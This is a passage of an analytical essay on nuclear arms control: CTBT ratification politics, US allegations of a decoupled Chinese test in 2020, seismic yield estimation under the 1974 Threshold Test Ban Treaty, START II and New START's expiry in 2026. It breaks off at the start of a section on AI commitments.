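In November 1999 Russian and Chinese officials said the Senate's vote would not stop their countries from ratifying the treaty. President Yeltsin sent it to parliament that month, and Russia later ratified it. Sha Zukang, the Chinese foreign ministry's head of arms control, said ratification was "only a matter of time", but China has still not ratified.

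In October 2023 President Putin announced that Russia intended to revoke its ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, and parliament revoked it the same month. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira write that Russian officials justified the step by pointing out that the United States had signed the treaty over twenty years earlier and still not ratified it. The officials also warned that Russia was ready to resume testing if the United States did. Russia remained a signatory and kept its domestic laws implementing the treaty.

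Russia's withdrawal of its ratification had little immediate legal effect, because the treaty was not in force and Russia still had a signatory's duties. But it made entry into force more remote. Of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty first, 36 had done so by 2016, and the withdrawal reduced the number to 35.

Russia does not seem to have suffered much diplomatically for the decision. The European Union wanted members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to "strongly regret" it, but members from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, were reluctant to criticize Russia by name.

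Other states continued to join the treaty slowly. By September 24, 2026, 188 states had signed it, one more than in February. On July 7, Tonga became the 179th state to ratify it, completing ratification across the Pacific, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). None of the nine states still blocking entry into force had changed its position.

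### Explosions too small to identify

Under the zero-yield standard, even a nuclear explosion equivalent to a few kilograms of TNT breaks the treaty. But in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026), Floyd said the International Monitoring System can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tons of TNT and above, and noted that 500 tons is roughly 3 percent of the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

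The threshold is this high because detecting a tremor is easier than identifying its cause. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, so it tends to produce strong compressional waves compared with shear waves, which move the ground from side to side. An earthquake, in which blocks of rock slide past each other, usually produces stronger shear waves relative to its compressional waves. Seismologists compare the two types of wave, but a weak signal may reach only one station clearly, and then they cannot locate the source precisely or check the pattern from other directions. Even a clear explosive pattern does not show whether the explosion was nuclear or chemical.

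Analysts can detect smaller explosions at known test sites, where they can compare a new signal with recordings of earlier events. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites two experts at the Livermore laboratory who wrote in 2020 that this method might detect underground explosions of a few tons or less.

A country can also muffle the explosion by detonating the device inside a large underground chamber, a technique called decoupling. In an ordinary underground test, the device sits close to the rock, which carries much of the shock to distant sensors. In a chamber, the hot gas first spreads through the empty space and pushes less sharply on the walls, so the seismic signal is smaller.

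Liang takes estimates of the muffling effect from a 2012 study by the US National Academy of Sciences. The greatest reduction on record, in a salt dome, made an explosion look 70 times smaller. The expected factor in hard rock was 20 to 40. A 300-ton explosion would therefore look like one of about 4 tons in salt, or 8 to 15 tons in hard rock. China's past tests at Lop Nur, its test site in the western desert, were in granite and other rock, so the hard-rock factors apply. According to the study, the tester also could not be sure how much muffling it would get, so a country relying on secrecy would have to allow for a louder signal than it planned.

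Whether such tests matter depends on their size. The same study estimated what a country could learn from them:

| Size of explosion | Possible uses |
|---|---|
| Just above the threshold for a chain reaction | Safety tests, some checks on design software, validating some simple fission weapons |
| Under 100 tons | Safety tests, developing low-yield fission weapons |
| 100 to 1,000 tons | Pursuing better implosion designs, proof-testing compact weapons |

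Explosions between 100 and 500 tons are the main difficulty, because they have real military uses but are too small for the network to identify confidently worldwide. This gives some support to the treaty's opponents in 1999, who doubted that anyone could verify a zero-yield ban. The treaty addresses this problem through on-site inspections, which could look for evidence that distant seismometers cannot provide, such as radioactive gas. But no inspections can take place until the treaty enters into force, so by not ratifying it, the United States has helped to deny itself this way of checking on Russia and China.

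### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

American reports on arms control compliance began suggesting in 2019, several years before the United States made a direct accusation, that Russia and China were probably conducting secret tests. The charge against Russia was that it had carried out very small experiments with a self-sustaining chain reaction. On China, TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* quotes an American report that cited extensive digging at Lop Nur, the use of explosive containment chambers and possible preparations to operate the site year-round.

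On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear explosion on June 22, 2020. He said China had used decoupling to conceal its tests and had prepared for others with yields in the hundreds of tons.

Liang describes this as the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. Krepon had warned in 2016 that if the United States denied being bound by its unratified signature, it would have no standing to complain when others ignored theirs. Rubio, who had denied that the signature was binding, was secretary of state when DiNanno spoke. The administration could avoid the contradiction by accusing China only of breaking its voluntary moratorium. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira summarize the charge that way.

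On February 17, DiNanno's colleague Christopher Yeaw said that a station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from Lop Nur, had recorded a seismic event of magnitude 2.75. He saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion, a singular explosion", according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

Other experts were less certain. On the day of DiNanno's speech, Floyd had said that the network detected no event consistent with a nuclear weapon test at that time. On February 17 he reported two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart and, by the coordinates he gave, about 60 kilometers from each other. Both were far below the 500-ton level, and he said the data did not allow the CTBTO to assess their cause with confidence.

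NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology institute, independently found a small signal from the region. The signal's compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as expected from an explosion. But NORSAR could not locate the source precisely, and earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when only one good station has recorded them. "We can't really confirm or deny whether a nuclear test took place," NORSAR's head of verification, Ben Dando, said in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*.

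China called the accusation "completely groundless" and said that the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. Its ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited Floyd's first statement as proof in an interview that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) summarized. But the alleged explosion was too small for the network to identify, so the network's failure to identify a test is weak evidence that there was none. Floyd's second statement, six days after the interview, further weakened Li's argument.

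China has also done little to remove the suspicion. Yeaw said that in earlier talks it had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States allows near its Nevada site, WTOP reported. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, from SWP, a German research institute that advises the government, also describes the seismic evidence as inconclusive, but finds that Beijing has not offered a convincing alternative explanation. It urges Germany to take seriously the possibility that China tested, perhaps more than once. China may also have a motive. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), suggests that tests could help China develop smaller warheads, so that it could put more of them on each missile.

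The public evidence is consistent with a small explosion but does not show that there was a nuclear one. Yeaw's confidence may rest on intelligence the United States has not released. He acknowledged in Geneva that some countries might not trust American assessments, and said he believed "more will be coming". An inspection soon after the event might have settled the matter. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira note that settling it after six years would be harder, even if the treaty entered into force.

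### Testing "on an equal basis"

At the end of October 2025, three months before DiNanno's speech, President Trump cited other countries' alleged tests as a reason to end American restraint. He announced that he had told the Department of War, his administration's name for the Defense Department, "to start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis".

It was unclear what Trump had ordered. The Pentagon tests missiles, while the Energy Department is responsible for testing warheads and regularly does so without nuclear explosions. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) reports that some listeners thought Trump meant missiles and others thought he meant nuclear explosions, and that later statements by the vice president and the secretary of defense did not settle the question. Energy Secretary Chris Wright quickly denied that the United States planned to resume nuclear testing.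 But in an interview broadcast a few days after the order, Trump complained that Russia and China tested while the United States did not, and said, "we're gonna test also."

The State Department has since moved closer to the explosive interpretation. In February, DiNanno mentioned Trump's order immediately before accusing China. When asked about testing plans in March, he said, "We're still assessing" (Salem, *State Department arms control head*, 2026). By August, Yeaw was arguing that suspected Chinese tests justified American preparations to resume explosive testing on an "equal basis" (Salem, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*, 2026).

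Taken literally, an "equal basis" would allow only small, hidden tests like those the United States attributes to Russia and China. A large underground explosion like those of the Cold War would go well beyond that. The administration has not said publicly which kind of test it means.

Yeaw's argument differs from the first Trump administration's position in 2018, which was that the United States would resume testing only if its warheads needed it. The argument is closer to Clinton's 1993 position that the United States would refrain from testing as long as no other nation tested. But Clinton did not resume testing even when China tested openly, whereas Trump's officials are basing their case on small explosions that outside experts cannot confirm.

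There are also practical arguments against testing. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reported that specialists expected other countries to follow an American test with their own and catch up on nuclear knowledge. The United States has data from 1,054 tests and China from 45 known ones, so China would probably learn more from each new explosion. Daryl Kimball, who now heads the Arms Control Association, also points to substantial opposition from Congress and the public.

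In November 2025 Putin responded to Trump's order by telling his ministries to draft proposals on whether to begin preparing for nuclear tests. On September 24, 2026, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, called the order "not just words" but a direct threat to the moratorium, in remarks carried by the Russian state outlet RT in *Захарова* (2026). She added that Russia was still observing the moratorium. Russia's position was therefore the same as in 2023, that it would not test first but would be ready to test if another country did.

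No government had openly resumed explosive testing by October 2026. In September, Kimball said that the Trump administration had taken no active steps toward testing that year, though he believed the White House was still exploring its options (Arms Control Association, *The CTBT at 30*, 2026). The absence of an American test shows little by itself, because even an administration determined to test might not have been ready within a year of Trump's order. The lack of visible preparation is better evidence that the policy had not yet changed in practice.

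### A chemical explosion and talks about visits

On September 30, 2026, the United States set off chemical explosives underground at its Nevada test site. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's warheads, said the experiment was meant to improve the detection of decoupled nuclear tests and that China had conducted such a test in 2020 (NNSA, 2026). Researchers placed the explosives and radioactive tracers in a tunnel and recorded the results with seismometers, low-frequency sound sensors, gas samplers and other instruments. They will use the data to check their models of how signals from underground explosions reach sensors.

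Better models may help analysts interpret the next suspicious tremor, but other governments would still have to trust the American analysis. Direct access to test sites would help more, and states could arrange it before the treaty enters into force. Kimball recalls that in 2005 his organization and others proposed confidence-building measures at the sites, which some governments dismissed as premature. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then the head of the NNSA, suggested that the United States, Russia and China let each other bring radiation detectors to their subcritical experiments. The visitors could then confirm that there had been no self-sustaining chain reaction.

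In October 2026 CNN reported that American and Chinese officials had been discussing reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. According to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), China raised the idea first, and the two sides considered American national laboratories and equivalent Chinese facilities. A fuller summary by the Chinese news site Guancha, *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026), adds that they also discussed visits to test sites. The talks were informal and at an early stage, mostly on the margins of meetings among the five permanent members of the Security Council, and American officials planned to continue them in the following months. Reuters could not confirm the report, and neither the White House nor the Chinese embassy immediately commented.

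The proposal did not yet have visible support from either country's leader. According to a summary of the report by Russia's Sputnik news agency (俄罗斯卫星通讯社), *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026), an American official said that Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping had met in September without discussing visits. Trump had instead expressed support for arms control talks among the United States, Russia and China. Beijing refuses to join such talks because, it says, its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two countries.

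Visits would be a smaller concession for China, because it would not have to accept limits on its weapons. They would also provide less evidence than CTBT inspections, since a host can choose what to show and when. A visit now could hardly establish what happened at Lop Nur in June 2020. Regular visits with instruments, along the lines Hruby proposed, could make small tests harder to conduct at the places the visitors saw, but it is unclear from the reports whether the two governments have discussed instruments.

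## Three comparison cases: the 150-kiloton test limit, START II and New START

The United States signed SALT II and the CTBT, ratified neither, and still kept to their main limits for years. Of the three comparison cases, only the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 was strictly a signed treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union both observed while it awaited ratification. The American and Russian legislatures approved START II, signed in 1993, in different forms, and it never entered into force. New START was ratified and expired on February 5, 2026. In September 2025, Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year as a political commitment.

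### The 150-kiloton limit

President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on July 3, 1974. It banned underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield, or explosive energy, above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Edward Ifft recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that he and the other negotiators wrote the treaty in five weeks, partly because the two leaders needed something to sign at their summit.

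The limit was higher than some American officials wanted. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then raised this to 150 because Defense Secretary James Schlesinger would accept nothing lower. At that level the treaty hardly affected the American weapons program. Large tests in Nevada were already shaking buildings in Las Vegas, while the Soviet Union had a remote Arctic site for bigger explosions.

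The limit also did not take effect until spring 1976, leaving both countries almost two years to finish their largest tests. The director of the Livermore laboratory later testified that American tests just before the deadline had supplied enough data for the warheads of the MX and Trident II missiles. He assumed that the Soviet Union had done the same.

A companion treaty, signed in May 1976, dealt with nuclear explosions for industrial purposes such as digging canals and putting out oil-well fires. Without it, a country could have tested a large weapon and claimed it was an excavation. To avoid having to judge a country's intent, the negotiators treated any explosion at a declared test site as a weapon test and any explosion elsewhere as a peaceful one, and applied the 150-kiloton limit to both. A group of simultaneous peaceful explosions could total 1,500 kilotons if none exceeded 150.

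In 1976 each government separately announced that it would observe the 150-kiloton limit pending ratification, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The two treaties remained unratified for another 14 years. President Carter, who wanted a comprehensive test ban, set them aside because he feared that senators would attach conditions that ruled one out. Presidents Reagan and George H.W. Bush opposed a comprehensive ban, and van der Vink and Paine argue that the two administrations also delayed ratification, because it would have drawn attention to stricter limits.

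Between 1976 and 1990 the United States carried out about 220 underground nuclear explosions and the Soviet Union about 278. Both countries had less reason to break the 150-kiloton limit because missiles were becoming more accurate, which reduced the need for very powerful warheads, and weapon designers were getting better at predicting the yield of a large weapon from a smaller test.

### Estimating yield from a tremor

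Neither country could measure the other's tests on site, so both relied on distant seismometers. Seismologists estimate yield in two steps. They first calculate the explosion's magnitude from the size of the ground motion in the opening seconds of the signal, correct it for distance, and average the results from several stations. A difference of one unit of magnitude means a tenfold difference in the size of the motion. They then convert magnitude to yield with a formula of this kind:

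magnitude = a + b × log(yield) + c

The constants a and b come from past explosions of known yield. The term c corrects for the rock beneath the test site, and most of the dispute over Soviet compliance came from errors in that correction.

The American formula was calibrated to the Nevada test site, where the deep rock is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of an explosion's seismic energy. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits the waves strongly. An explosion there produces a larger signal at distant stations than an equal explosion in Nevada, so analysts who don't correct for the difference overestimate its yield. American scientists had known of the problem since the 1960s. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device called Longshot on an Alaskan island where the rock also transmits waves well, and the Nevada formula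 gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

The United States classified its values for a and b, but an example with invented numbers shows how much the correction matters. Suppose b is 0.8 and a Soviet explosion registers 0.4 units higher than one of equal yield in Nevada. Without any correction, the estimated yield is too high by a factor of 10^(0.4/0.8), or about 3.2, so a 150-kiloton test looks like about 470 kilotons. With half the proper correction, the factor is 10^(0.2/0.8), or about 1.8, so the same test looks like about 270 kilotons, and any test above about 84 kilotons appears to break the treaty.

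When the 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force office that monitored foreign tests began to report Soviet yields well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the office's scientific advisers agreed unanimously that it needed to correct for Soviet geology, but they recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, and the United States applied roughly that much. The advisers wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. The smaller correction made analysts less likely to miss a real violation but more likely to mistake a lawful test for one.

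### The charge of "likely" violations

In the 1980s the Reagan administration repeatedly told Congress that Soviet tests were a "likely" violation of the 150-kiloton limit. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) accepted the charge and blamed the United States for entering an agreement without ironclad verification.

Officials also said that seismic estimates were accurate only to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Pentagon witness told senators that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been as large as 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test has less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below. A cheater also could not control whether a test measured too high or too low. If the errors were independent, the chance of two such tests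 both measuring within the limit would be less than one in 1,600.

This argument works for random errors, which differ from one test to the next, but not for the geological error, which shifts every estimate from the same site in the same direction. To remove that error, the Americans needed signals from Soviet explosions whose yields they knew.

Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reviewed the evidence in 1988. Its *Executive Summary* reports that, depending on the method, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates of yield above 150 kilotons. About as many American tests came out above the limit when analysts measured them the same way. Such results are expected if both countries tested up to the limit, because about half of all measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion will come out above 150. The office concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with compliance.

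Still, Ifft writes that nobody outside Russia seems to know whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded the limit, by accident or on purpose, and that it is unclear how often the United States did so by accident. The two governments had expected some mistakes and agreed in advance to treat "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" as a subject for consultation rather than a violation.

The treaty did contain a remedy for the geological error. Its original protocol required each country to hand over data on its test sites, including the yields of two past explosions in each geologically distinct area, but only once the treaty was ratified. American senators hesitated to approve the treaty because they doubted the yield estimates, which remained uncertain partly because the United States had not ratified it. The CTBT has a similar problem, since its on-site inspections cannot begin before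 it enters into force. The exchange of data might not have resolved the senators' doubts, however. The *Executive Summary* points out that the protocol gave neither country a way to check the yields the other reported, and that many experts questioned the value of unchecked data.

### The joint experiments of 1988

Private scientists were the first to place American instruments near the Soviet site. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the site. Arms Control Wonk's *Joint Verification Experiments*, by Michael Krepon, credits this project with prompting the two governments to run their own experiments. Ifft gives more weight to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who was pressing for a comprehensive ban. Reagan offered to negotiate further limits on testing,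 step by step, if Gorbachev would first help fix the verification of the two older treaties, and Gorbachev agreed. The private stations probably made it harder for either government to claim such cooperation was impossible.

Reagan wanted to measure yields on site with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a second hole, drilled about ten meters from the one that holds the nuclear device. When the device explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. Instruments at the surface record how fast the cable shortens, which shows how fast the shock wave is traveling. A larger explosion drives a faster wave through the same rock, so analysts can work out the yield. An error of one meter in the distance between the device and the cable can change the estimate for a 150-kiloton test by about 50 kilotons.

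On August 17, 1988, Soviet scientists watched and measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, the first phase of the Joint Verification Experiment (Reagan Library, 1988). American scientists did the same in Kazakhstan on September 14. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, this was the first time that scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories had worked together.

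According to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite, CORRTEX measured the American explosion in Nevada at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers, which American officials considered unreliable, had measured 140 kilotons. American officials said that the test was clearly below the limit. They may well have been right, since CORRTEX had an uncertainty of about 30 percent. But the same allowance for error would have excused many of the Soviet tests that American officials had complained about.

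The episode also gave some support to the Office of Technology Assessment's finding that seismic methods could match CORRTEX once scientists had calibrated the Soviet site, though one test is thin evidence. Four Soviet explosions whose yields a Soviet journal published in 1989 provided somewhat better evidence. Estimates based on signals recorded in Norway agreed with all four yields to within 30 percent.

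Van der Vink and Paine believe that American officials favored CORRTEX largely to delay a comprehensive ban, because it cannot detect a secret test. It works only if the host country announces a test and lets visitors drill beside it. Paine worked for the NRDC and was hardly neutral. But Frank Gaffney, who opposed a test ban and had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that some officials regarded CORRTEX's limitations as virtues for the same reason.

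Whatever the motive, the experiments cleared the way for ratification. In June 1990 the two governments agreed on new protocols that allowed on-site yield measurements of tests above 50 kilotons and inspections of those above 35. The Senate approved both treaties by 98 votes to 0 that September, and they entered into force on December 11. The United States never used its new right to measure Soviet tests, because the Soviet Union had conducted its last one seven weeks earlier.

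Reagan's administration accused the Soviet Union of violating both SALT II and the 150-kiloton limit, but in 1986 it abandoned only SALT II. Suspicion of cheating therefore cannot fully explain that decision. A more important difference was probably how much each agreement restricted American forces. Under SALT II, the Navy had to retire older submarines as new ones arrived, whereas the testing limit left every existing weapon in place and allowed the United States to keep testing new ones.

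### START II and missile defense

George H.W. Bush and Russian President Boris Yeltsin signed START II on January 3, 1993. It would have reduced each country to between 3,000 and 3,500 deployed strategic warheads, from the 6,000 that START I allowed. It also banned MIRVs on land-based missiles and required Russia to scrap its heavy missiles, the weapons that had most worried Paul Nitze in 1979. A ten-warhead missile in a silo is a tempting target because an attacker can destroy all ten warheads with one or two, and its owner may feel pressure to fire first.

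The US Senate consented to START II in January 1996. According to NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit, senators attached a condition requiring the president to seek their approval if he wanted to cut the arsenal below START I's ceilings before START II entered into force. They were trying to keep the president from carrying out the treaty informally.

The State Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, took much longer. Bunn and Rhinelander (1997), in *The Duma-Senate Logjam on Arms Control*, identify three main objections. Russian legislators resented NATO's plan to admit Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, distrusted American missile defenses, and thought the treaty would cost too much.

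The objection about cost arose because Russia kept a larger share of its warheads on MIRVed land-based missiles than the United States did. Under START II, Russia would have had to scrap those missiles and, if it wanted to match American numbers, build many new single-warhead missiles. Replacing 50 ten-warhead missiles, for instance, would have taken 500 of them.

Missile defense mattered because smaller forces are easier to defend against. A system that could stop 200 warheads would make little difference against 6,000, but it might stop most of the few hundred that survived a surprise attack on a smaller arsenal. The ABM Treaty of 1972 had restricted such defenses. Boese (2002, *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*) writes that many Russian politicians who disliked START II came to value it as leverage for preserving the ABM Treaty.

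Clinton and Yeltsin tried to meet these objections in 1997. Their governments agreed to move START II's final deadline from January 2003 to the end of 2007. They also agreed on how to distinguish the long-range missile defenses that the ABM Treaty restricted from the shorter-range ones it permitted. For a future START III, the presidents set a goal of 2,000 to 2,500 warheads, so that Russia could build fewer new missiles and still keep up.

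The Duma approved START II on April 14, 2000, by 288 votes to 131, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brief Chronology of START II*. But the Russian law forbade the exchange of ratification instruments until the United States approved the new deadline and the 1997 agreements on missile defense. Under the law, Russia could also leave START II if the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty. In a statement that day, Putin (2000), then acting president, urged the United States to complete its part.

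The Senate never voted on the 1997 package. Bunn and Rhinelander had predicted this problem three years earlier, because some Republican senators wanted to end the ABM Treaty and could block any agreement that updated it. The two legislatures had therefore approved different terms, since the Senate had accepted the 1993 treaty and the Duma had accepted it with a later deadline and conditions that the Senate did not meet.

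### Russia's exit and the cuts that followed

The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty on June 13, 2002. The next day Russia declared that it "does not consider itself bound any longer" by the duty not to defeat START II's object and purpose. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Hails Post-ABM Era as Moscow Treaty Comes Under Spotlight* (2002) includes the English text. The statement closely follows Article 18 of the Vienna Convention. It came five weeks after the Bush administration had ended its duties under the Rome Statute in much the same way.

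Boese calls the Russian announcement more symbolic than substantive. START II had been unlikely to take effect since 2000, and on May 24, 2002, Putin and President George W. Bush had signed a replacement, the Moscow Treaty. It limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012, 1,300 fewer than START II's range, although the two treaties counted warheads differently. The Moscow Treaty did not require either country to destroy warheads or missiles, and it had no verification system of its own.

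Both countries wanted these cuts anyway. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told senators that the Moscow Treaty "simply codifies unilaterally announced reductions". Joseph Biden, by then chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, said the United States would have cut its arsenal to the same number whatever Russia did.

The new treaty did not include START II's ban on MIRVed land-based missiles, but the United States eventually did what the ban had required. In 1991, according to the Federation of American Scientists, it had 500 Minuteman missiles with three warheads each and 50 Peacekeepers (earlier called the MX) with ten each. By 2004 the Pentagon was retiring the Peacekeepers, which *Minuteman ICBMs Soldier on As Peacekeepers Get Mothballed* (Gilmore, 2004) presents as part of the Moscow Treaty. On June 16, 2014, technicians in Montana removed the extra warheads from the last MIRVed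 Minuteman, a step that Air Force Global Strike Command (2014) attributed to New START and a 2010 review of nuclear policy. This was six and a half years after START II's extended deadline, and officials no longer connected the changes with START II.

Russia also reduced its forces, but it kept MIRVs on land. Boese noted that the end of START II allowed Russia to extend the life of old missiles such as the heavy SS-18, a cheaper way to stay at the permitted number of warheads. In 1997 Bunn and Rhinelander correctly predicted that aging missiles and a shortage of money would shrink the Russian force in any case, "but probably not in the pattern required by START II". The United States could more easily give up MIRVed land-based missiles because it had many of its warheads on submarines. Giving them up would have been expensive for Russia, which kept them once the treaty was dead.

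Bunn and Rhinelander had suggested that the two presidents use parallel unilateral steps while treaties were stuck. The best precedent came in the autumn of 1991, when George H.W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from Europe and all of those on surface ships, and would dismantle more than 3,000 warheads. Gorbachev responded with similar measures, and neither leader asked a legislature for approval. Such steps work well when both governments want to get rid of the same weapons, but they offered no obvious way to make Russia give up missiles it wanted to keep.

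### The end of New START

The United States and Russia signed New START in 2010, and it entered into force in February 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. In 2021 the two governments extended it for five years, the longest extension the treaty permitted.

By the time it expired, New START had lost much of its verification system. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023 but promised to respect the numerical limits. Russia stopped sending data on its forces, and the United States then stopped too. Even so, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, though it said Russia might have exceeded the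 warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024.

*New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that on September 22, 2025, Putin proposed that both countries keep to New START's central limits for one year after the treaty ended. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea. But on February 4, 2026, the day before the treaty expired, the Russian foreign ministry said it had still received no formal reply. The next day Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead.

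Also on February 5, the news site Axios reported that American and Russian negotiators had discussed an informal arrangement during talks in Abu Dhabi about the war in Ukraine. Both countries would observe the limits for at least six months and begin negotiating a new agreement. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed that they had discussed arms control. But he said it was "hard to imagine any informal extension in this sphere", even though Putin's own proposal had been informal.

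On February 11 Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told the Duma that Russia would respect the limits anyway, "as long as the U.S. doesn't exceed these limits". He said Russia had reason to believe the United States was in no hurry to abandon them. Six days later Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state who had presented the evidence for a Chinese test, was asked about a possible "gentleman's agreement" to keep to the limits. "I know of no such agreement," he replied, according to RFE/RL's *New START*. He added that the limits no longer bound the United States.

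Only Russia had therefore made a promise, and it was conditional. The United States might still have stayed below the limits, but it would not have broken a promise by exceeding them. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the two governments were not discussing the subject and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

### What each side could deploy

It is hard to establish what the two countries have deployed since February. They stopped exchanging data on their deployed forces in 2023, and without inspections each government has to estimate the other's warheads from a distance. Estimates of how many warheads each could add are better, and the table gives those that the Federation of American Scientists published when the treaty expired.

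| Where the warheads would go | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 more, at considerable cost in time and staff | About 400 more |
| Submarine missiles | A realistic 400 to 500 more, over many months | 200 to 300 more |
| Bombers | Up to 800 weapons available, the first within days or weeks | Hundreds, relatively quickly |

These figures describe capacity, and the organization considers a maximum buildup highly unlikely. The United States has taken at least one preparatory step. The Navy had disabled four launch tubes on each ballistic missile submarine to comply with New START, and in July 2025 Congress provided $62 million that the Navy could use to convert tubes back after March 1, 2026. The work would probably take months or years.

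The American objections to keeping the limits concerned the weapons New START left out. Yeaw divided American, Russian and Chinese weapons into six groups, one long-range and one shorter-range for each country, and pointed out that the treaty had covered only two. China's arsenal was growing, and no treaty limited it. The concern predated Trump's second term. In June 2024 an official on President Biden's National Security Council had said that the United States might need to deploy more warheads in the coming years.

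Rose Gottemoeller, who had been the chief American negotiator of New START, warned senators that if the United States ignored Putin's offer and began to expand its forces, Russia could add warheads faster. Her argument seems stronger for a single year than for a longer period. Both countries had planned their new weapons on the assumption that New START's limits would hold, so a year's restraint would have done the United States little harm and left it free to negotiate with China. Over a decade, the growth of Chinese forces might make such restraint riskier.

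### Putin's offer and Reagan's pledge

Lavrov's promise resembles Reagan's 1982 pledge. Each government said it would stay within limits that did not legally bind it, provided the other did the same. Unlike Reagan's pledge, which had a Soviet counterpart, Lavrov's has no American one. The two also differ legally, because a signed treaty awaiting ratification may carry some duty under Article 18, while an expired treaty carries none. The parallel statements of 1977 on the expired SALT I Interim Agreement are a closer legal precedent.

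Reagan's policy lasted about four and a half years, and he set no end date. Putin offered one year, and Lavrov later described a commitment that would last as long as American restraint did. Lavrov's condition was also more exact, because it referred to numerical limits that the United States either exceeds or does not. Reagan's promise not to "undercut" the SALT agreements left room for reversible departures.

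Those limits are harder to check than SALT II's were. SALT II mostly counted launchers, which satellites could see, whereas New START limited deployed warheads and relied on inspectors to look inside selected missiles. Putin's offer included no verification. Without inspections, American intelligence could conclude in 2024 only that Russia "may have" gone slightly over the limit. When the 131st bomber put the United States over the SALT II ceiling in 1986, it was public knowledge. If the Navy put extra warheads on its submarines today, Moscow might suspect it long before it could confirm it.

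### The Shenzhen declaration

On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, and issued what they called a peace declaration. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they gave no timetable for the dialogue and announced no plans for arms control talks. Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and said nobody would be forced to comply.

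Unlike Reagan's pledge, the Shenzhen declaration referred to no numerical limits, so no number of new warheads would clearly violate it. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association called the statement on nuclear war "positive" but said much more than rhetoric was needed. Even if Trump had accepted Putin's offer, the year of restraint would have had only eleven weeks left when the three leaders met.

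## What happened to AI commitments when governments changed, 2023 to 2026

In Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump and Xi also agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. Two years earlier, Xi had agreed with President Biden on the narrower point that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. Trump returned to office between the two agreements, on January 20, 2025. Biden's administration had issued, negotiated or joined most of the AI commitments that existed at that time, and few of them had legal force.

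The table shows where the Trump administration stood on each of the main commitments by early December 2026.

| Commitment | Who could check it | Trump administration's position |
|---|---|---|
| White House company commitments, July 2023 | Nobody officially | No known endorsement or rejection |
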